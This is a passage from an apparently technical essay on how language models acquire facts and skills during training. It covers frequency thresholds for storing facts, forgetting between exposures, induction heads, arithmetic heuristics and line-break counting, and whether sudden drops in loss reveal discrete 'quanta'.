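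Suppose every fact takes up the same amount of storage, and storing any fact lowers the loss on its token by the same amount. If a model stored a rare fact but not a common one, swapping them would lower its mean loss. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore stores the most common facts until it runs out of room. This is the quantization model with facts as the quanta, except that the order of learning follows from minimizing the loss.

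For example, suppose there are 10,000 facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $k$th most common has frequency proportional to $1/k$. This is reasonable for some facts, since *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a Zipfian distribution for mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo-2's training text. Suppose also that the loss is 8 bits on a fact the model hasn't stored and 0 on one it has.

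| | Room for 1,000 facts | Room for 2,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the facts stored | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all occurrences covered | 76% | 84% |
| Mean loss over all occurrences (bits) | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Loss on the 500th fact | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on the 1,500th fact | 8 | 0 |
| Loss on the 5,000th fact | 8 | 8 |

Doubling the storage adds 1,000 facts and has no effect on the other 9,000. If we increased the storage one fact at a time, the 1,500th fact would go from absent to present in a single step.

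Each doubling of storage covers about another 7% of occurrences until the model has stored everything. The mean loss therefore falls by a constant amount per doubling, whereas a power law requires it to fall by a constant fraction. To produce a power law, the frequencies would have to fall somewhat faster than $1/k$, as in the quantization model, and the list would have to be much longer.

### When facts compete with other text

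Most text isn't a list of facts, and storage that a model uses for grammar or style isn't available for birth dates. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the amount models stored about people they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked out what this competition implies. Let $M$ be a model's capacity in bits, and suppose its loss on ordinary web text is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$. One more bit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by about $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A bit spent on a fact with frequency $f$ lowers the mean loss by $f$. The model should therefore begin storing the fact when $f$ exceeds a threshold,

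$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

As a model grows, each extra bit of capacity it uses for web text lowers the loss by less, so rarer facts become worth storing. A model can have enough capacity for a fact and still not store it, because other text is a better use of that capacity.

Gu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as correct only if it matched exactly. With biographies of 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose quickly to over 60% as model size increased from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The model size at which this rise occurred was larger when the biographies made up less of the text.

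They also kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies, with three seeds for each share:

| Share of training tokens from biographies | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

More training didn't make up for a low share. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. At 45%, recall reached 58% after about 450 exposures. This contradicts the quantization model's assumption that a fixed number of examples is enough.

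Surprisingly, removing people from the training data can help a model recall more facts. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on biographies of 1.28 million people, and recall was near zero even when the biographies made up 30% of the tokens. Keeping fewer people made each one appear more often. Recall was still near zero when they kept 62.5% of the people, but the model recalled about 40% of the facts when they kept only 56%. A frequency threshold, below which the model learns almost none of the facts, explains these results well.

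They measured the threshold directly by dividing 10,000 people into 100 groups with different frequencies and finding, for each model size, the most common group with recall below 80%. The threshold frequency was proportional to $M^{-1.15}$, while the predicted exponent was −1.28. Doubling the model therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of 2.2 instead of the predicted 2.4. They found a similar trend in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, but the slope varied between families. For these models, they used questions based on Wikidata and took Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency.

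All of these figures are averages over many people. Exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look abrupt, but Gu and colleagues also saw the transitions in validation loss. A bigger problem is that their theory allows the model to store only part of a fact. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common facts of 8 bits each and the model has room for 4,000 bits. It could store 500 facts completely, with a loss of 0 bits on those and 8 bits on each of the others, or store half the information about every fact, with a loss of 4 bits on each. The mean loss is 4 bits either way. The losses on individual people would distinguish the two cases, since only the first produces two clusters.

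### Changes across sizes and changes within a run

The storage argument is about finished models. It predicts that a fact will be absent from one model and present in a slightly larger one, but not how the larger model learns it. At the end of training, the smaller model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 1% and the larger one 95%. The larger model's probability could still have risen slowly, over 100,000 training steps. A fact could also appear suddenly in every training run, whatever the model's size.

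Zucchet and colleagues studied changes within a single training run. Their main model was a transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters, trained on synthetic biographies. For each person, they reserved 5 of the 25 sentence templates per type of detail for testing, so the model couldn't do well just by memorizing sentences.

They compared the loss with a "no knowledge" baseline. For example, each person attended one of 200 universities, so a model that knows the list but nothing about the person has a loss of $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. A lower loss means the model has learned something about particular people.

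The loss fell quickly to this baseline, stayed there, and then fell again as the model began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, and the same three phases appeared with different model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes.

To find out what was happening during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at various stages of training. They then trained a new model from scratch and made it use the saved model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They concluded that the original model had spent the plateau learning to use a person's name to look up a detail about that person.

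This ability is useful for every person in the dataset, so it explains why the model starts learning about individuals late, but not whether it learns each fact suddenly. After the plateau, the model learned the facts progressively. Models trained on ordinary text presumably learn how to look up facts by training on the most common ones, so they wouldn't need another plateau for each rare fact that appears later in training.

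The end of the plateau also made some predictions worse. As soon as the model learned about people in the training data, it started making confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. The loss would therefore fall on the first group while rising on the second.

### Small gains and forgetting

The best evidence for gradual learning comes from an earlier experiment. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and kept training them, occasionally inserting passages about fictional people and events, which the models couldn't have seen before.

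In the main experiments, each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either verbatim or paraphrased. At every step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of the right answer on three kinds of test: an exact sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence that required combining several statements.

The average log probability rose right after each exposure and then declined until the next one. The exact sentences gained the most and the combined statements the least. Repeating the same words gave larger immediate gains than paraphrasing, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods ended up with similar results.

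The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter model, but later checkpoints of the same model gained no more than earlier ones. If this holds generally, a model recalls more facts as training continues because it has seen more of them often enough, not because it gets better at learning them.

Forgetting can create a kind of threshold even without a storage limit. Suppose each exposure lowers a fact's loss by 0.35 bits, and by the next exposure the model has forgotten a fraction $\phi$ of everything it has gained on that fact. The gain after each exposure approaches

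$$\frac{0.35}{\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 5%, the total gain approaches 7 bits, so a fact whose loss starts at 8 bits ends up near 1 bit. If $\phi$ is 50%, the gain never exceeds 0.7 bits, however long training continues. This simple calculation explains why 3,000 exposures might not be enough in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, because the total gain depends on how much the language model forgets between exposures.

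But it produces a soft threshold. When $\phi$ is small, a fact that comes up twice as often loses about half as much between exposures, so its total gain is about twice as large. Facts of intermediate frequency are therefore partly learned. The storage argument predicts a much sharper division, which better fits the abrupt changes in validation loss that Gu and colleagues found.

Chang and colleagues propose a stricter limit, which they call the learnability threshold. They found that the remaining share of a gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps. (They call this a power law, but it is a logarithmic decline.) Extending the line to zero gives the number of steps after which the model would have forgotten the fact completely. They suggest that the model can't learn a fact if the gaps between its appearances are longer than that. This is a hypothesis about natural text,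 extrapolated from passages inserted into the training data, and they expect the limit to vary between facts.

Zucchet and colleagues consider their results consistent with these, although they saw more forgetting, probably because they changed the training data more drastically. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and found both learning and forgetting throughout pretraining. With so much forgetting, a single checkpoint can be misleading about whether a model has learned a fact.

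### Following single facts

The results of the experiments with synthetic people and inserted passages are averages, but a few studies have followed individual real facts. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows how a model's predictions change over training. One example is the probability of "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is the city of" in Pythia-70M.

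The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" first became the most probable next token at step 8,000. But it ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and was behind other tokens for most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000. At step 32,000 its probability was 3.0%, a loss of 5.1 bits. By the end of training it ranked first again, with a probability of 8.2%, or 3.6 bits.

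It's hard to say when this model came to know the capital of Japan. Its first correct answer came at step 8,000, but it later lost the answer and relearned it. Even at the end, it gave the right token a probability below 10%. One of the main competing tokens was "the", which can follow "the city of" in ordinary text, so the curve partly reflects phrasing rather than knowledge of geography.

The 14M, 70M and 160M models all learned "Tokyo" at some point, again with reversals. Only the 160M model learned "Paris", and its probability later declined. Okada and colleagues call this a capability threshold, but they had only one run at each of the three sizes, so the difference could also be due to the random seed.

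*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) excludes temporary successes by dating a fact to the first checkpoint after which the right answer's margin stays above a fixed threshold. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples in the training text explained about 78% of the variation in these margins over training, even for new facts. So in models this small, much of what looks like factual knowledge may come from the statistics of short strings.

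Larger models also show evidence of partial knowledge. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested OLMo-7B at 40 points during training. When the answer was a person's name, it was often among the model's ten most probable answers fairly early, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that related facts can help a model make an educated guess. The paper therefore measures how recall changes with the number of times a model has seen a fact, instead of looking for one critical exposure.

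### Recall of rare facts in large models

Two studies from 2026 measured factual recall across a much wider range of model sizes. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real. Their main analysis used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The quality of the references followed

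$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Size and topic explained 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and 74% to 94% within individual model families.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula by proposing that each fact has a threshold for recall. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The model recalls a concept if its signal, which grows with the concept's frequency, is stronger than the interference, which shrinks as the model grows. Different facts cross this threshold at different model sizes, so average recall rises smoothly. But they chose the sigmoid for convenience rather than deriving it from the thresholds, so a good fit doesn't show that the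 thresholds exist.

They also note that scholarly concepts follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.23, very close to the slope Michaud and colleagues found for their token clusters, but that slope is too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

Their test doesn't follow any single fact, because each model generates its own list of references. A larger model might score higher by reproducing the same references more accurately or by listing different ones.

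In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) of Pine AI asked every model the same questions, on topics such as the founding years of obscure institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

Much of this trend's smoothness comes from how Li built the test. Li divided the questions into seven equally weighted tiers, and most tiers are defined by the smallest reference model that could answer that tier's questions. The first five reference models range from half a billion to a trillion parameters. If each could answer every question up to its own tier and none above it, the score would rise by four-sevenths, or 57 points, over that range. That is 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters, very close to the measured trend.

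Li describes each tier as a step function, but the accuracies are averages over up to 200 questions and rise gradually. In the steepest tier, a tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by only about 30 points. We would expect this pattern whether each fact had a sharp threshold at a different size or models gradually became more likely to answer each question correctly.

Li also discarded about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Li attributes these reversals to ambiguous answers, but the filter would also remove facts that the smaller model knew and the larger one didn't. We therefore can't use the remaining questions to measure how often larger models still know the facts that smaller ones know.

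Li has released the questions, so researchers could use them to track individual facts across a family of open models. They would need to record the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model gave it, since that probability could rise steadily over several model sizes before a model first answers correctly.

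## Does a sudden drop show a single piece of knowledge, and a gradual one many heuristics?

One interpretation is that the shape of a token's loss curve reflects how the model predicts that token. On this view, a single drop suggests that the model has learned one thing, such as a fact or an algorithm. A loss that falls at many scales suggests that the model has learned many heuristics, partial rules that each make the right token somewhat more likely. Michaud and colleagues call the two cases monogenic and polygenic, terms that imply this interpretation.

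The inference does follow from the quantization model, given some extra assumptions. Suppose a network learns quantum $k$ at scale $a_k$, and that this immediately lowers the loss on token $i$ by a fixed amount $\delta_{ik}$. Then

$$\ell_i(a) = \ell_i(0) - \sum_{k:\,a_k \le a} \delta_{ik}.$$

We could then count the quanta behind a token by counting the drops in its curve. But this works only if the network learns the quanta at different scales, learns each one abruptly, and gets the same benefit from each regardless of what else it has learned. We can't check these conditions from loss curves, so we need cases where researchers have traced the mechanism inside the model.

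### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If the current token, A, appeared earlier, the head raises the probability of the token that followed it there. This relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token information about the one before it, so the circuit normally requires at least two layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and over the same period these models got much better at using context. Before this period, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. Afterward it was about 0.4 nats lower, and this gap stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

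The change also left a small bump in the aggregate loss curve, which is very unusual. A model can go from very poor to nearly perfect on one token in 10,000 without visibly changing the mean loss. Induction heads affect far more tokens than that because the same rule works for any repeated sequence.

Olsson and colleagues also plotted the loss on two tokens from the opening of a Harry Potter book. One was "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. Its loss fell dramatically as the induction heads formed. The other was the start of "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Its loss rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now expected it again. (POLCA found similar opposing changes along a single direction.)

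The drop on "leys" fits the inference quite well, since one identifiable mechanism formed around the time of the drop. But the model hadn't learned anything about the Dursleys in particular. We might easily have concluded from the curve for "leys" alone that it had memorized the name.

Two experiments also suggest that the induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix information from a token with information from the token before it. One-layer models, which had not shown the improvement before, then did, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared.

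They didn't do these removals in their full-size models, where the evidence is mainly correlational. They also suggest that models may be learning at this point how to combine layers in general, which would let other mechanisms form at the same time as induction heads. In that case, a single drop could mark the arrival of several mechanisms.

### One drop from three smooth components

Even the induction circuit has several parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied them in small two-layer transformers. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters with a label after each, then a third image of one of those characters, which the network had to label. The researchers assigned labels at random for each input, so the network could only find the answer by matching the third image to an earlier one and copying its label.

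The loss first plateaued at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. At this stage the network had learned to give about equal probability to the two labels it was shown, instead of guessing among all five possible labels. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%.

To find out what caused the drop, Singh and colleagues supplied some of the circuit's computations from the start of training, so that the network had to learn only the rest. The drop lasted about 200,000 training iterations with nothing supplied, and about 75,000 with the first layer's computation supplied. When the network had only to learn to copy a label to the output, the loss declined smoothly and exponentially, with no plateau or sudden drop. When it had only to learn the matching, the curve was also closer to an exponential.

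They concluded that the circuit has three interacting components: passing information forward from the previous token, matching, and copying. They illustrate the interaction with a simple loss function for three vectors,

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2,$$

where the stars mark the target values. The gradient for each vector contains the product of the other two, so small starting values produce a plateau and then a sudden drop, as in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues. If we fix two of the vectors at their target values, the third approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau.

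It isn't clear whether we should count this circuit as one quantum or three. It produces one drop, but it can be divided into components, which can develop smoothly. Which component determines the drop's timing also varies. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. Using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop, so we can't tell from its timing alone which component the network was slow to learn.

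Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent but suggested that they might be better understood as a hierarchy, in which some depend on others. A hierarchy would fit induction heads better. It would also mean that the point at which a model learns a quantum depends on more than how often the quantum helps predict text.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four general-purpose language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic very differently from small transformers trained only on modular addition. The small transformers learn general algorithms. Arithmetic seems like a good candidate for a single quantum because one such algorithm can add any two numbers.

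They used problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers small enough for each to be a single token. To find the relevant parts of the network, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this shifted probability from the right answer to the other problem's answer. This method is called activation patching.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator in an arithmetic problem together at the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this computation. Many of them respond to simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is in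 a certain range or is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

Suppose a model starts with 1,000 equally likely answers to 226 − 68 and learns four rules. For simplicity, let each rule eliminate every answer that doesn't fit it, although real neurons only make some answers more likely.

| Rule added | Answers left | Loss (bits) | Fall (bits) |
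|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10.0 | |
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Even | 16 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ends in 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 (158) | 0 | 1.6 |

If the model learns the rules at four different scales, the loss drops four times, as we would expect for a polygenic token. If it learns them all at about the same scale, the loss drops once.

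The order of learning matters too. If the model learns that the answer ends in 8 before it learns that the answer is even, the second rule doesn't reduce the loss. The benefit of a heuristic therefore depends on which others the model already has, contrary to the assumption of a fixed $\delta_{ik}$. When rules overlap, there can be fewer drops than rules learned, even if the model learns each rule suddenly and at a different scale.

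Removing neurons confirmed that the models combine heuristics. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer, and because some neurons had never responded to all the problems they should have. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

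On arithmetic problems it got wrong, Llama3-8B had slightly more relevant heuristic neurons than on problems it got right, but they gave somewhat less total support to the right answer. Success therefore depends on how strongly the heuristics favor the right answer, which a list of the heuristics the model has learned would not show.

The evidence about training is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. Those already present at each checkpoint accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. But they started at step 23,000 because it was their earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so if the ability arrived suddenly, it did so before their analysis began. They also tracked neurons and accuracy, not the loss on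 individual answers. The study is strong evidence that models use many heuristics for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that having many heuristics makes the loss fall gradually.

### One skill with a family of features

Predicting line breaks in text with a limited line length also looks like a single skill, and these line breaks formed a cluster in two of the studies described earlier. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out in detail how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts them.

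The model must count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum line length from earlier lines, work out how much space is left, and compare that with the length of the next word. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break instead.

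The model represents the character count with ten features, which are patterns of internal activity. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap. For example, one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. But we can also describe the same activity as a position on a single continuous curve that twists through six dimensions. Many attention heads each contribute part of this curve, and several others compare it with a similar curve for the line length. Removing the six dimensions substantially raised the loss only when the next token was a line break, so the mechanism is specialized.

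We could count this as one quantum for the skill, four for the steps, ten for the features of the character count, or none, since position on a curve is continuous. Gurnee and colleagues consider the discrete and continuous descriptions equally valid and useful for different purposes.

They studied the model only after training, so we don't know how the loss on line breaks fell during training. But a mechanism like this could easily improve gradually. Suppose the model knows the next word and the line length but makes normally distributed errors in its character count. If the next word is $x$ characters too long to fit and the errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the model gives the line break a probability of $\Phi(x/s)$. The table shows the loss in bits for two line breaks.

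| Standard deviation of the count (characters) | Next word 4 characters too long | Next word 12 characters too long |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The loss on both tokens falls gradually as a single mechanism becomes more precise, and it falls earlier on one token because that case is easier. Someone who saw only the curves might call both tokens polygenic and think they depend on different quanta. An error of a few characters is realistic. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was 5 characters.

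### Learning the options before the answer

The loss on a right answer can also fall a long way before the model gets any better at picking it over wrong ones. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues compared the log probabilities of right and wrong answers in three multiple-choice tasks, using Google's LaMDA models. While accuracy was still close to chance, both rose together as the models grew. They separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially.

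One way this could happen is that a model first learns to choose one of the listed options and only later learns which one is right. Singh and colleagues' network did much the same when it settled on the two labels in front of it. The probability of the right option is the probability of giving any of the options, multiplied by the probability of picking the right one from among them, so the loss splits into two parts:

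$$\ell = -\log_2 P(\text{listed}) - \log_2 P(\text{right} \mid \text{listed}).$$

Here is an invented example with four options:

| All four options | Right option | Each wrong option | Loss on the right option (bits) | Part due to the list | Part due to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 8% | 2% | 2% | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 96% | 24% | 24% | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
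| 96% | 90% | 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

About 80% of the total fall in loss happens before the model can do better than guess. If the model suddenly learns to use the list, the token will have a large, sudden drop in loss that reflects only the format of the question. The drop that reflects knowledge of the answer is much smaller and could be gradual.

This can't be the whole explanation of Wei and colleagues' result, though, because the right and wrong answers still improved together when they rescaled the probabilities of the options to add up to 100%. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model gives 97% to one option, chosen without regard to the question, and 1% to each of the others. Its average loss on the right option is

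$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.04) + \tfrac{3}{4}(6.64) \approx 5.0 \text{ bits}.$$

A larger model that gives each of the four options 25% has a loss of 2 bits. Its average loss is 3 bits lower than the smaller model's, on right and wrong options alike, although both models get only a quarter of the questions right. On individual questions, the loss on the right option falls by 4.6 bits in three cases out of four and rises by 2 bits in the fourth. Learning not to be overconfident could therefore produce large drops on many tokens at once.

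*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that, for this reason, the loss on right options is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions. It reports a case where the losses on right and wrong options began to diverge only toward the end of training. The paper makes a similar point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average if the right answers are evenly distributed. One that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, even though neither model uses the question.

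A better test of knowledge is whether the right option becomes more probable relative to the wrong ones. Ordinary text doesn't list the options, but we can often construct them, as in the earlier comparison of Canberra with Sydney.

### Why the curve isn't enough

These cases show that we can't reliably infer the number of quanta from how suddenly the loss falls. Several mechanisms or components can produce one sudden drop, and a single mechanism can produce a gradual fall. The loss can also drop for a reason unrelated to the knowledge we are interested in.

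Widely spaced model sizes make the first problem worse. The seven Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues used have six gaps between them. Suppose that 10% of tokens depend on one quantum and 90% on two, and that each quantum is equally likely to appear in any gap. Both quanta will then appear in the same gap for a sixth of the two-quantum tokens, or 15% of all tokens. In total, 25% of tokens will show a single drop, and 60% of those will depend on two quanta. So if polygenic tokens are common, as Michaud and colleagues believe, most tokens that look monogenic could be polygenic.

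They acknowledge this possibility when discussing tasks that improve suddenly with scale. In their theory, such a task might depend on a single quantum or on several that are close together in the order of learning.

Wang and colleagues have much finer data, but they face the same problem. They describe the loss as dropping once the model learns the relevant pattern, which suggests one pattern per drop. However, they measured only losses, and a circuit with three interacting components could also produce a curve with a single learning time. The similar timing across seeds doesn't show how many mechanisms are involved either.

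Gradual curves are even less informative, because we can approximate any falling curve with small steps. If a loss falls by $\Delta$ in total, a staircase of $n$ equal steps can stay within $\Delta/(2n)$ of it everywhere. For a fall of 8 bits, 20 steps can stay within 0.2 bits, which could easily be less than the variation between seeds. If we also allow quanta that make some predictions worse, as induction heads do for "Mrs Potter", we can account for rising curves as well, and then no individual loss curve could count against the quantization hypothesis.

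Michaud and colleagues conceded that smooth learning might be the simpler explanation, and said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also mentioned a more radical alternative, that larger models learn different things altogether instead of adding quanta to what smaller models know.

One response is a weak quanta hypothesis, which still holds that a model's knowledge consists of separate mechanisms but no longer claims that we can identify them from loss curves. Most tokens could depend on many mechanisms, and a mechanism could take a long time to form. The rival view is that smoothness is fundamental. On this view, training continuously adjusts the whole network, and separate mechanisms are just a convenient way to describe the result.

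The known mechanisms partly support each view. Induction heads and the character count are specific enough for researchers to find them, remove them and predict which tokens' loss will rise, as the weak hypothesis requires. But the heuristic neurons and the character count are both poorly described as "learned or not learned", because the neurons contribute in varying degrees and the count is a position on a continuous curve.

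The weak hypothesis must also rule something out, or it will be as hard to refute as the polygenic interpretation. It could do this by requiring the same mechanism to explain improvements on many different tokens. If a token supposedly depends on four quanta, we should be able to find other tokens that depend on each of them, and disabling one quantum should affect the tokens that depend on it much more than the rest.

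### Looking for the mechanism in the model

To show that a token's loss dropped because the model acquired a particular mechanism, researchers need to find the mechanism after the drop, show that it was absent before, and check that the loss returns when they remove it. They can express the effect of removal as a fraction of the original drop:

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{removed}} - \ell_{\text{after}}}{\ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{after}}}.$$

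For example, suppose the loss on a token fell from 7.6 bits to 0.3 during training, and rises to 7.0 when researchers remove a mechanism. Then $R = 6.7/7.3 \approx 0.92$, so the mechanism accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the model uses many heuristics, removing any one of them will usually give a much smaller $R$. Damaging the whole network would also give a high $R$. To rule that out, researchers can check that the loss on unrelated tokens barely changes and that removing a random part of the same size has little effect. Gurnee et al. and Nikankin et al. both included random comparisons of this kind.

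A low $R$ is harder to interpret, because networks often have several copies of a mechanism. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. But when the researchers kept the strongest head and removed all the others in its layer, accuracy was still 98%. The heads were doing the same job, so the network could do without any one of them. Experiments should therefore remove groups of components and test what each component can do alone.

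$R$ can also be greater than 1 if a new mechanism replaces an old one. Removing the new one then leaves the model with neither, so its loss may be higher than before the drop. In the same network, heads in the first layer reduced the loss directly early in training but no longer did by the end.

Because a flat loss can conceal progress, showing that the mechanism was absent beforehand means measuring the mechanism itself at checkpoints throughout the plateau.

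None of the four studies completes this test for an individual token in a large language model:

| Study | Followed the mechanism from before the improvement? | What did removal show? |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | Yes | Most of the benefit from context disappeared, in small models |
| Singh and colleagues, induction heads in a small network | Yes | Single heads mattered little because of redundancy |
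| Nikankin and colleagues, arithmetic | No, only from step 23,000 | Accuracy fell almost to zero |
| Gurnee and colleagues, line breaks | No, only in the finished model | The loss rose mainly on line breaks |

Arithmetic may be the easiest gap to fill, because it wouldn't require training a new model. Pythia-6.9B has 22 public checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 22,000, all before the analysis by Nikankin and colleagues begins. At each checkpoint, researchers could record the loss on each answer and count the heuristic neurons that support that answer. This would show whether the loss on single answers drops suddenly, and whether the heuristics appear together when it does.

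## Can sudden drops be predicted or brought forward?

In the quantization model, the time a network takes to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often that quantum is needed to predict text, so counting examples would predict a drop and adding more would bring it forward. Frequency does predict a good deal, but learning time also depends on how far back in the text the model has to look and on which skills it already has.

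### What goes with early or late learning

Wang and colleagues compared the average learning times of different groups of tokens:

- **Frequency:** Models learned common vocabulary entries earlier than rare ones, across almost the whole frequency range.
- **Context:** For each token, they found the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the performance the model had with the full context. The longer this stretch, the later the model learned the token, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens.
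- **Domain:** Books, papers and general web text came first, mathematics and knowledge-oriented text came next, and reasoning, question answering and code came last. Code had the latest average of all.

The drops came slightly later for Chinese tokens than for English ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the tokenizer, the balance of languages in the training text, or sparser patterns in Chinese.

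These three predictors overlap. A variable name in a program may be a rare string that last appeared 200 tokens earlier, so models could learn code late because its tokens are rare and depend on distant context, rather than because of anything special about code. Code's share of the training text probably matters too. We would need to fit all the predictors together to separate their effects. Averages also don't show how well we could predict when a model will learn a particular token.

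The frequency of a vocabulary entry is also only a rough substitute for use frequency. "Of" is one of the most common words in English, but predicting it in the middle of an obscure book title requires knowledge that is useful for almost no other text.

### Finding the right place to look

A longer context could delay learning for two reasons. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, correlations between distant tokens are weaker, so a model needs more text to detect them. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the network also has to discover which earlier tokens to use.

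Small transformers were trained to predict successive rows of colored cells. Each cell depends on three neighboring cells in the row above, according to one of 256 rules, and the model has to infer the rule from the earlier rows. Longer rows make the three relevant cells harder to find without making the rules more complicated.

The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with longer rows it stayed on a plateau and then dropped. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the model's attention toward the relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. Using more rules or more colors didn't lengthen the plateau. So in this task, whether learning looked gradual or sudden depended mainly on how hard the relevant cells were to find.

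However, the relevant cells were always in the same relative position. In ordinary text, the word a model needs could be almost anywhere, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns whose positions vary may behave differently.

### Skills that depend on other skills

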